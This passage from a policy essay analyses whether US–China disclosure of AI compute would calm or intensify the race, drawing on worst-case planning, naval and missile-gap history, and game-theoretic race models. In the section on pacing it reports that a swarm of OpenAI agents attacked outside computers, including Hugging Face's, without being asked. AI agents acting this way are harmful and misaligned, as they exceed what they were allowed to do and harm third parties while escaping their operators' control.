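Here *s* is the loss from being one unit short and *e* is the loss from having one unit too many. If *s* is nine times *e*, *q* is 0.9, so the planner prepares for a figure that the rival has a one in ten chance of exceeding. As *s* grows, *q* approaches 1 and the planner prepares for the worst-case estimate, the highest figure that seems plausible.

Overestimating the rival in a race for a dangerous technology also shifts effort from safety to speed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) illustrates this with the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations, but the US government didn't know how far Germany had got and put speed first. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb"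 if he had known the Germans would fail.

In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed and the work continued at full speed.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading state holds 3.6 million H100-equivalents and believes its rival holds between 1 and 3 million. (The numbers in this example are invented.) It wants at least twice as much as the rival might have, so it assumes the rival has 3 million and sets a target of 6 million.

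The rival really holds 1.6 million and wants at least a third of what the leader has. Once the leader reaches 6 million, the rival needs 2 million, so it buys another 400,000. The leader sees these purchases but still doesn't know what the rival started with, so it raises its high estimate to 3.4 million and its own target to 6.8 million, and the rival responds again. Each round is two-thirds the size of the one before, so the build-up eventually stops, but only once the leader holds 8.4 million and the rival 2.8 million.

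Suppose instead that the rival declares its stock before any of this happens, and inspectors check the declaration well enough to narrow the range to 1.4–1.8 million. The leader plans against 1.8 million and needs 3.6 million, which it already has. The rival wants a third of that, 1.2 million, and already has more, so neither side has a reason to buy more chips.

| | No declaration | Checked declaration |
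|---|---|---|
| Leader's range for the rival's stock | 1–3 million | 1.4–1.8 million |
| Figure the leader plans against | 3 million | 1.8 million |
| Leader's first target | 6 million | 3.6 million |
| Stocks when the build-up ends | 8.4 million and 2.8 million | 3.6 million and 1.6 million |

The leader's planning figure falls by 1.2 million. Only 400,000 of that comes from the drop in the range's midpoint, from 2 million to 1.6 million, and the other 800,000 comes from the smaller margin of error. If the declaration had exactly confirmed the leader's best guess of 2 million, with the same narrow margin, the leader's target would still have fallen from 6 million to 4.4 million.

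But disclosure calms a worst-case planner only when it lowers the top of the estimated range. If the inspectors had found between 2.8 and 3.2 million chips, the target would have risen to 6.4 million.

An unchecked declaration does much less. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the leader sees only two possibilities, a 20 percent chance that the rival holds 3 million and an 80 percent chance that it holds 1.6 million, and prepares for anything likelier than one in twenty. The rival declares 1.6 million. A rival with that stock would say so, but the leader thinks a rival with 3 million would make the same declaration four times out of five. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the larger stock is now

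(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

The leader's fear has dropped from 20 percent to 17 percent, and its plan stays the same.

If inspectors find nothing and would have caught the hidden chips nine times out of ten, the probability that the chips exist falls to 2 percent, and the leader can stop preparing for 3 million. If they would have caught the chips only half the time, the probability falls to 9 percent, which is still too high. With these numbers, inspections change the leader's plan only if they would catch the hidden chips at least about three times in four. A weak inspection scheme could therefore have most of the political drawbacks of a strong one and hardly any of its benefits.

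### An accurate declaration that Britain didn't believe

Something close to the unchecked case happened in 1909. Three years earlier, Britain had launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that navies had to start counting their modern battleships again almost from zero, and Germany began building dreadnoughts too. In the winter of 1908–09, the Admiralty learned that German yards were gathering materials and placing some contracts ahead of schedule, and it suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. It expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and thought 21 possible.

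The cabinet was split between ordering four new ships that year and ordering six. The Conservative opposition campaigned for eight, and the government eventually ordered eight.

In March 1909 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Germany had promised Britain it would not have 13 dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, until the end of 1912. Britain had no way to check this, and Germany's early shipbuilding contracts made it look doubtful.

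In April 1912, Britain had about 15 dreadnoughts in service and Germany had nine, a little over half of what the Admiralty had expected. By the end of the year Germany had 13, the number it had said it would have. Winston Churchill, who had argued for four ships in 1909 and ran the Admiralty by 1912, wrote in *The World Crisis*, "There were no secret German Dreadnoughts."

The German declaration was accurate but did almost nothing to calm Britain. An inspection might have helped, though it would have shown only what was in the yards. The British also feared that Germany could build faster than it said it would, and inspectors could not have learned much about a shipyard's spare capacity by counting hulls. Compute disclosures have the same problem, since a state could declare every chip it owns and still have a large order on the way.

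Britain later proposed that the two navies exchange building dates and ship dimensions and let their attachés visit each other's yards. Germany accepted an exchange of information in principle in 1911, but a crisis over Morocco damaged relations that summer before the two sides had settled the details, and no agreement followed. In the wider naval talks, the German chancellor mainly wanted a British promise of neutrality in a continental war. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict something like this, because Germany had little reason to open its yards unless it got something in return.

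### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. It tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by saying that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 in a year.

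American intelligence had little evidence against these boasts. In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. U-2 flights found no large deployment, but they covered only part of the country. President Eisenhower also couldn't use the secret photographs to answer his critics in public. John F. Kennedy won the presidency in 1960 after campaigning on the missile gap.

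The spy satellites that began returning film in August 1960 could cover far more ground. In June 1961, American analysts still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational missile launchers. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was even lower, probably four to six, while the United States already had several dozen missiles. Washington announced that October that it was well ahead, and the Soviet leadership took the exposure badly.

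Together, the German case and Khrushchev's success show how lopsided worst-case planning is. Britain discounted a reassuring statement even though it was true, while the United States gave weight to Khrushchev's false and alarming one. A planner who prepares for the top of the range has to take seriously any claim that might raise it, but needs proof before trusting a claim that would lower it. A weak state can therefore frighten a strong one with little effort, though it may regret how the strong state responds.

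The September 1961 count was credible and cut the top of the estimated range by three-quarters, so it should have kept worst-case estimates from driving a build-up. Yet the American build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, explained it in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said the Soviet force had been very small in 1961, but Soviet industry could have enlarged it greatly within a few years. There was no evidence that Moscow meant to do so, but a planner had to prepare for "the worst plausible case". With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The satellites had removed the uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but McNamara then planned for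 the number it might build.

Domestic politics mattered as well. In *The Best and the Brightest*, the journalist David Halberstam describes a meeting where White House aides argued that 450 new Minuteman missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed. Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, then, and McNamara answered that Congress would murder them if they asked for fewer.

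The corrected count from satellites may still have limited the American buildup. Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and McNamara might have found it harder to refuse if he had believed the Soviets were ahead. But the case gives little support to the idea that a government will stop building once it learns it is ahead.

A chip declaration would face a milder form of McNamara's problem. China can't expand chip production as quickly as analysts feared the Soviet Union could expand missile production, because it lacks access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. But it can import chips, and one large shipment from Nvidia could make a declaration out of date. To reassure its rival for more than a few months, a state would also have to declare its orders and factory output, and update those figures often.

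### How much of the American build-up comes from fear of China

The example and both historical cases assume that the leader's purchases depend on its estimate of the rival. That is only partly true of American compute. Even if China secretly had three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the five largest US cloud companies alone would still own more than four times as much as China.

A reassuring Chinese declaration about its chip count would give American companies no reason to cancel orders, because they buy chips to serve customers and beat each other. If they were worried only about China's chip count, they could have stopped buying long ago. Americans are more worried that a Chinese lab might catch up in model quality if American labs slowed down. Knowing how much compute China has could ease that fear, so disclosure is more likely to affect how carefully American companies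 develop AI than how many chips they buy.

### The case for spending the lead on caution

This question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when the heads of rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should raise their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

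Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. And over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

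Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On this view, the size of the lead determines how much the United States can slow down for the sake of caution, so a better measurement of the lead would help it decide how far to slow.

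The American lead leaves little room for caution when measured in time. Wang puts the best American models six to nine months ahead of China's, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Parrack argues for counting the lead in compute instead, because it is larger and the US could use it to rebuild its lead in models. He defines pacing as running research on new models below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute labs use for it, while continuing to deploy existing models.

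He estimates that a leading US lab's 3.5-to-1 compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. The speed-up is smaller than the compute ratio because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. His two figures are consistent with research speed growing as the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87.

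If that is right, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it let its lead disappear and then returned to full speed, it would gain about eleven months on its rival in the following year.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow progress at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. He also warns that the lead matters little if China can steal the models or copy them by training on their outputs, and wants labs to use the time to improve their security.

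All this rests on rough numbers, and the result changes a good deal if China pools its chips. If pooling cut the US edge to 2 to 1, the same square-root rule would make American research only 1.4 times as fast. Parrack's claim about the compute left over for other uses is shakier. He supposes that China puts half its compute into research and that each US frontier lab matches this with a small fraction of its own, leaving the United States with about 17 times as much as China for deployment. That ratio is right if the American labs together spend the equivalent of half of China's stock (8.5 divided by 0.5), but it would be 14 if four labs each spent that much. That amount would not be a small fraction of any lab's compute either, since half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 was about 30 percent of what OpenAI was using.

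Parrack made his case from public estimates, so American leaders can tell they are ahead without a Chinese declaration. A verified declaration could make them more confident about how far ahead they are. If China's labs might have twice the compute that analysts think, the American compute advantage could be as low as 1.75 to 1 and the speed advantage only 1.3. A cautious official would have to plan for those lower figures, and a declaration that ruled them out would make a longer slowdown easier to defend.

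Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if Washington is considering pausing or pacing AI development, it also needs to make a serious effort to ensure that China shows restraint in return. This makes disclosure more important, because the United States can't tell whether China is holding back without some idea of how China is using its data centres. But a count of China's chips would be weak evidence of restraint, since it doesn't show what they are used for.

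### The case for widening it

A known lead can also make a government want a bigger one. The Institute for Progress presents its estimate of the American lead in a paper on how to increase it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urged Washington to tighten export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models. The company thought these steps might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic links the two responses by arguing that a large lead makes caution possible, because in a close race companies release products without proper testing and governments avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. In May it hoped to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the year or two that Amodei said in September he wanted to spend on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) kept both parts of the argument, calling for coordination with China on AI safety while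 "holding the line on export controls".

The argument is coherent, but it depends on the leader eventually stopping to use the time it has gained. Anthropic didn't say how large a lead would be enough, and companies and officials who profit from being ahead can always find reasons to want a slightly larger one. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) presents the lead as a reason to accelerate. On the day of the essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

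Events that autumn support the sceptics. Anthropic and OpenAI paused training on new models but largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards, and neither announced a formal pause, according to the Center for American Progress. A coordinated slowdown would probably need President Trump's help, but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he spoke of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns.

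In November, a new US export rule stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, which had legally supplied as much as a quarter of their computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). If the United States had eight times China's usable compute before the rule, losing a quarter of China's compute would raise the ratio to almost 11 to 1. The ratio would rise slightly further if American companies rented the chips instead, which the Journal said could happen.

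A few months is a short test, and the administration might have closed the loophole whatever it knew about the ratio. Still, by 2026 the United States had been ahead in compute for years, and nobody had slowed down because of it. The calls for pacing came after AI agents had got out of control. The lead seems to make restraint easier for a government or company that already wants it, but it doesn't seem to give others a reason to slow down.

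### What reaches the trailing state

Britain in the 1909 naval scare and the United States during the missile gap had each overestimated a weaker rival, so an accurate count was good news for them. China has less compute than the United States, so an accurate count of American compute would be bad news for it.

Suppose Chinese planners believe that the United States holds between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents, and an American declaration narrows this to between 13.5 and 14.5 million. Their worst-case estimate falls by 9 percent, but even 13.5 million leaves China far behind. The declaration confirms their fear of being behind, and they can no longer hope that outside estimates were too high.

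Beijing could still benefit indirectly if a more confident Washington slowed its research or relaxed its export controls. But a declaration doesn't commit the United States to doing either, and the November rule won't have encouraged Chinese officials to expect concessions.

Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious of American proposals for pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies police themselves and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. A Chinese official could make the same complaint about the United States. In Lawfare's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib conclude that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to back its offer of a mutual deal with a threat to restrict trade, which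 is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach is itself undermining progress toward a global framework for AI safety.

A Chinese planner preparing for the worst might imagine that the US military or intelligence agencies run a large secret programme. If the United States declared its compute in a checked register that included those agencies, it could calm that worry by showing that no such programme exists. But the register would have to identify who uses each cluster, and American agencies would resist that as strongly as Chinese ones would.

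## What formal models of technology races predict

A government that learns its rival's strength may change how many chips it buys and how carefully its developers work. Game theorists have modelled the choice of how carefully to work since 2013. In their models, two rivals who discover that they are far apart mostly become more careful, while two who discover that they are close cut corners to win. The gap in these models is in overall capability, where the American lead is much smaller than its eight-to-one lead in chips. The chip lead alone therefore doesn't show that the rivals are far enough apart to be in the safer case.

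### A race with a shared disaster

Most of these models start from the same simple race. Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a capability *x*, which represents its money, talent and hardware and is fixed during the race. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. Only the winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

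A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity. At *η* = 0 the state doesn't mind who wins, and at *η* = 1 its rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety makes a state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely if it does, and a state has more reason to take that risk as enmity rises.

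Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, solved the case where the better performer always wins. They had teams of AI developers in mind, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, the teams usually differ so much that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. With two teams, the level of safety depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *μ*/(2*η*).
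- If each knows only its own, it chooses *x*/(1 + *η*).
- If both know both, the leader chooses *Δ*/*η*, where *Δ* is the gap between them.

Safety can't exceed 1, so any higher result counts as 1. Averaging over all possible pairs of teams gives the overall risk of disaster.

| Enmity *η* | Range of capability *μ* | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
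| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, sharing information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close, however strong they are. Close pairs are more common than weak pairs when *μ* is large. In the third row, with less enmity and a narrower range of capability, public knowledge is safer.

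Complete ignorance is the safest condition in all three rows, but it isn't realistic because governments have at least some idea of their own strength.

### Why a wide gap is safe once both sides know about it

The formula for the leader's safety comes from what the laggard could do about it. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and its victory would then be worth about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *η*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

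(1 − *η*)*s* ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*η*.

The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition. The laggard's safety is then 1 − *η* times the leader's.

With enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by only 0.09 must cut safety to 0.1 to win, so its victory ends in disaster nine times out of ten. A lead of 0.45 lets it keep safety at 0.5, and a lead of 0.9 or more lets it take every precaution and still win.

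Comparing this with the formula for a state that knows only its own capability shows when disclosure helps. A leader with capability 1.4 and no information about its rival chooses safety of 0.74. If it learns that the rival has 0.3, it raises its safety to 1, but if it learns that the rival has 1.3, it drops to 0.11. In general, disclosure raises the leader's safety when its capability is more than 1 + *η* times the laggard's, which is 1.9 times in this example. (The exception is a leader with capability above 1 + *η*, which would choose full safety without any information.)

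### Races that luck can decide

In a real race the better performer sometimes loses. In the model introduced earlier with the example of the atomic bomb, Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving state *i*, with performance *k*ᵢ, a probability of beating state *j* of

*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)).

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, both states have an even chance regardless of performance. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues solved.

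The table gives results for enmity of 0.9 when each state knows both states' capabilities. The last column comes from solving the same model at *m* = 6.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety, unlimited decisiveness | Laggard's safety, unlimited decisiveness | Disaster risk, unlimited decisiveness | Disaster risk, *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% | 49% |
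| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 4% |

Luck makes close races safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win, but it makes lopsided races slightly more dangerous, because the reckless laggard sometimes wins. At a gap of 0.9 and *m* = 6, the laggard wins 18 percent of the time with a technology that works only 30 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly report averages over all possible pairs of states. With *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, they find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives a disaster risk of 31 percent with public knowledge and 36 percent with private knowledge at *m* = 4. At *m* = 7, the risks are 47 and 45 percent, respectively.

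The crossover happens because states in the two conditions respond differently as decisiveness falls and luck matters more. States that know they are far apart quickly become more careful, since cutting corners gains them little. A state that knows only its own capability can't rule out a close rival, so it keeps taking risks. When decisiveness is high, this advantage of public knowledge is smaller than the harm from pairs learning that they are closely matched.

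Changing *m* from 4 to 7 raises the risk by more than switching between public and private knowledge does at either value. The extra danger from public knowledge also disappears again at the extreme. With the same *μ* and *η* and unlimited decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of 49.5 percent in both conditions. Public knowledge is the riskier condition in that limit if

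*μ* > [(1 + *η*)² + *η*²] / (3*η*),

provided *μ* is at least 1 + *η*. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first term as a cube, but the algebra gives a square.) At enmity of 0.9, every *μ* from 1.9 upward satisfies it.

These averages matter when choosing a disclosure policy before knowing who is ahead. The United States and China already know who is ahead, so the rows of the table are a better guide for them. If the capability gap between them is wide, high decisiveness is no reason to keep the gap secret.

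### Whether the AI race is decisive

Nobody has measured *m* for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when researchers know what they have to do and low when they are still searching. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready. It spent heavily, and by 1944 the project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP.

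The 2022 draft applies this to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more chips, the race is probably decisive, and Emery and colleagues conclude that teams would reduce the danger by obscuring their performance. If developers still need new ideas, the race is less decisive and openness is safer.

AI development since then has given mixed evidence. Automated AI research could make a small lead grow quickly, but copying and theft of models make a lead easier to lose. The AI race may also have no finish line, since companies release one model after another and several can succeed at once.

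Emery-Xu and colleagues partly address this last problem by letting the loser's technology also cause harm. As the loser's share of the danger grows, risk rises in all three information conditions, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and the loser is usually more careless. This weakens the case for a known wide gap, which is safest when a losing laggard's carelessness does no harm.

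### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases and judge how much risk the laggard took in each. The table shows these judgments, with the cases sorted by the size of the gap and by whether the states knew about it.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Low risk (South Africa's nuclear programme) | High risk (intercontinental missile race) |
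| Public knowledge | High risk (space race) | Low risk (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

In the missile gap case, the United States wrongly believed it was behind, whereas China rightly believes it has less compute. The space race case rests on the American reaction to Sputnik, which demonstrated what Soviet rockets could do, and a list of rockets might not have had the same effect.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only case in which a laggard knows it is far behind and holds back, which makes it the most relevant to China. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but see that a race would be futile. But treaty members also get access to civilian nuclear technology, and a country that started a weapons programme would risk retaliation, so it's hard to say how much of their restraint comes from knowing the size of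 the gap. Exchanging chip counts alone would not give China a similar reward or threaten it with retaliation.

South Africa is a weak example of a close race. It built six weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off an arms race, but that may be because it had no nearby rival ready to compete.

So the historical cases fit the model without testing it. Its authors chose them as illustrations, and each has other plausible explanations.

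### Laggards who still have a chance

Knowing the gap between rivals does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which each state can, in each period, deploy its technology or wait and perhaps learn more about it. There are three levels of knowledge, and the technology is perfectly safe at the third. At the lower levels, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, with a high risk of disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better. Both states always know each other's level.

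The result depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's inferior technology works. Multiply enmity by the chance that the laggard's technology settles the race, through victory or disaster, when the laggard tries it. Under certain conditions on the other risks and the speed of progress, this product determines which kind of race is riskier:

- If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.
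- If it is somewhat higher, a tie is riskier than a gap, because the laggard holds back unless it catches up.
- If it is high, a gap is riskier than a tie, because the laggard gambles on technology that it doesn't understand well. The leader may then take more risk as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard in a technology race to a runner near the end of a footrace. Runners who are level can win without cheating, and those far behind have given up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

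In the simpler models, by contrast, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. The difference comes partly from the option to wait. A state that is behind can win now only by deploying its riskiest version, but once it has caught up, it can deploy one it understands.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

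Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. When both players had moved safely in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of moving unsafely by about a quarter. If the opponent had just moved unsafely, a player's odds of doing the same were about 80 percent higher.

The finding about position is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after their planned hypotheses had failed, and it is statistically significant only when they control for each player's first move. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the players behaved more like the frustrated runner than like a laggard who calmly accepts defeat.

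### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Most of these models are about how carefully states race and leave out the possibility that both might stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. They note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each advance brings more profit but exposes both firms to a risk of permanent collapse. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if its rival stops too.

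If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival will see this and follow. If firms learn this only after a delay, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that aren't sure their rival is rational and fear it might never stop. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make cooperation harder, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping together becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough.

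A chip declaration would be a poor way to monitor a joint slowdown, because it doesn't show what the chips are used for. The two countries would also need to show that, and quickly.

### What chip counts would reveal

In the public-knowledge condition, each state knows its rival's overall capability. A compute declaration would reveal only one input to it.

The result can depend on how capability is measured, because two countries can be far apart on one measure and close on another. In the simplest model with enmity of 0.9, disclosure makes the leader more careful if the leader is more than 1.9 times as capable as the laggard. If capability were proportional to national compute, a ratio of eight to one would be far above that threshold. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, which is right at the threshold. If China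 pooled its chips and cut the American research advantage to 1.4 times, disclosure would make the leader less careful. The 1.9 threshold is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true level of enmity.

Measuring the lead in time gives a similar result. A capability gap of 1 in the model equals the performance that a state gives up for complete safety. If complete safety would delay a state by one to two years, roughly the time Amodei wanted for safety research, and American models are six to nine months ahead, as Wang estimates, the gap is between 0.25 and 0.75. With enmity of 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness, the leader's safety would be between 0.28 and 0.83. That range covers both a reckless race and a fairly careful one, and counting chips would do little to narrow it.

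A chip declaration might therefore mislead. If American officials took an eight-to-one lead in chips for an equally large lead in capability, they might allow more caution than the true gap justifies in the model. That could be good for safety in the short run, but they might abruptly drop the caution if a Chinese lab then released a system as good as the best American one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause. It includes the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence and technological uncertainty. Chip counts provide some evidence about the capability gap but little about the other three.

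The models also compare full knowledge of a rival with complete ignorance of it. The United States and China are already in between, since each can read outside estimates of the other's compute. A declaration would narrow those estimates, so it would probably affect safety less than going from ignorance to full knowledge does in the models.

Treating each country as a single racer is another problem. When Armstrong and colleagues allow several teams and make all capabilities public, how much care the leader takes depends on its lead over the second team, whatever country that team is in. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had only about a tenth more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. If compute measured capability, OpenAI would have more reason to cut corners on safety because of Google DeepMind than because of China. That race would be less dangerous if there is less enmity between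 the two American companies than between Washington and Beijing, as may well be the case. But China declaring its compute wouldn't change the gap between the two companies.

These models also leave out sabotage and attack, which bargaining models of war cover separately, and they fix each state's capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to raise its military budget much. That is doubtful for AI, given how fast OpenAI's compute has grown. A real laggard can respond to bad news by buying more chips, but a laggard in their model can only change how much safety it gives up.

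## Whether a declared gap spurs catch-up racing

A trailing state that learns how far behind it is can also respond by building faster. If Beijing endorsed a declared compute ratio of eight to one, Chinese leaders might spend heavily on chips, or they might decide that the chip race is lost and compete over something else. Both reactions have precedents. But China began its chip drive long before anyone proposed a declaration, and shortages of memory and chipmaking machines now limit that drive more than any lack of will.

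### Why a number might speed things up

Chinese industrial planning relies on numerical targets. The five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, released on 15 September 2026, calls for annual revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). An official American compute total would give planners another figure to aim at, but they already have an unofficial one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

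A declaration would also help anyone in China who wants a bigger budget. A chipmaker seeking subsidies has to persuade officials who have other uses for the money, and an official compute ratio would strengthen its case. Wounded prestige could also make officials more willing to spend.

### Why a laggard might give up

Economists who study contests expect a competitor who is hopelessly behind to save its money rather than race to catch up, because extra effort would barely change its odds. They call this the discouragement effect.

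A simple model, adapted from one that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, shows when discouragement wins out. Suppose the leader holds *L* chips, the trailing state holds *y*, and the trailing state's chance of winning is *y*/(*y* + *L*). Let *V* be what it would pay, counted in chips, to turn certain defeat into certain victory. It then does best with a stock of

*y* = √(*VL*) − *L*,

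or with no chips at all if that number is negative. The table uses invented figures, in millions of chips.

| Value of winning (*V*) | Best stock if the leader has 5 | If the leader has 14 | If the leader has 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 26.6 | 38.9 | 47.5 |

News that the leader is stronger makes the trailing state want more chips if winning is worth more than four times the leader's stock, and fewer if it is worth less than that. A state that thinks defeat would be a catastrophe is in the bottom row and responds to every increase by building more, while a state with less at stake eventually drops out. The difficulty of catching up also matters, because doubling the price of chips for the trailing state halves *V*, the number of chips that winning is worth to it.

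The formula leaves out limits on production. A state that wants 39 million chips but can make only one million will make one million, whatever its rival declares.

It also leaves out the option of entering a different contest, as China has partly done. In the testimony that Brookings published, Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Chan attributes their preference for spreading AI through the economy partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the shortage of chips and capital, so the shortage seems to have partly discouraged them from pursuing artificial general intelligence.

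If Chan is right, *V* is fairly low for Chinese leaders, but American rhetoric could raise it. The Cairo Review's essay describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and adds that officials in Beijing are certainly aware of this belief. A gap of eight to one would not discourage someone who shares it.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

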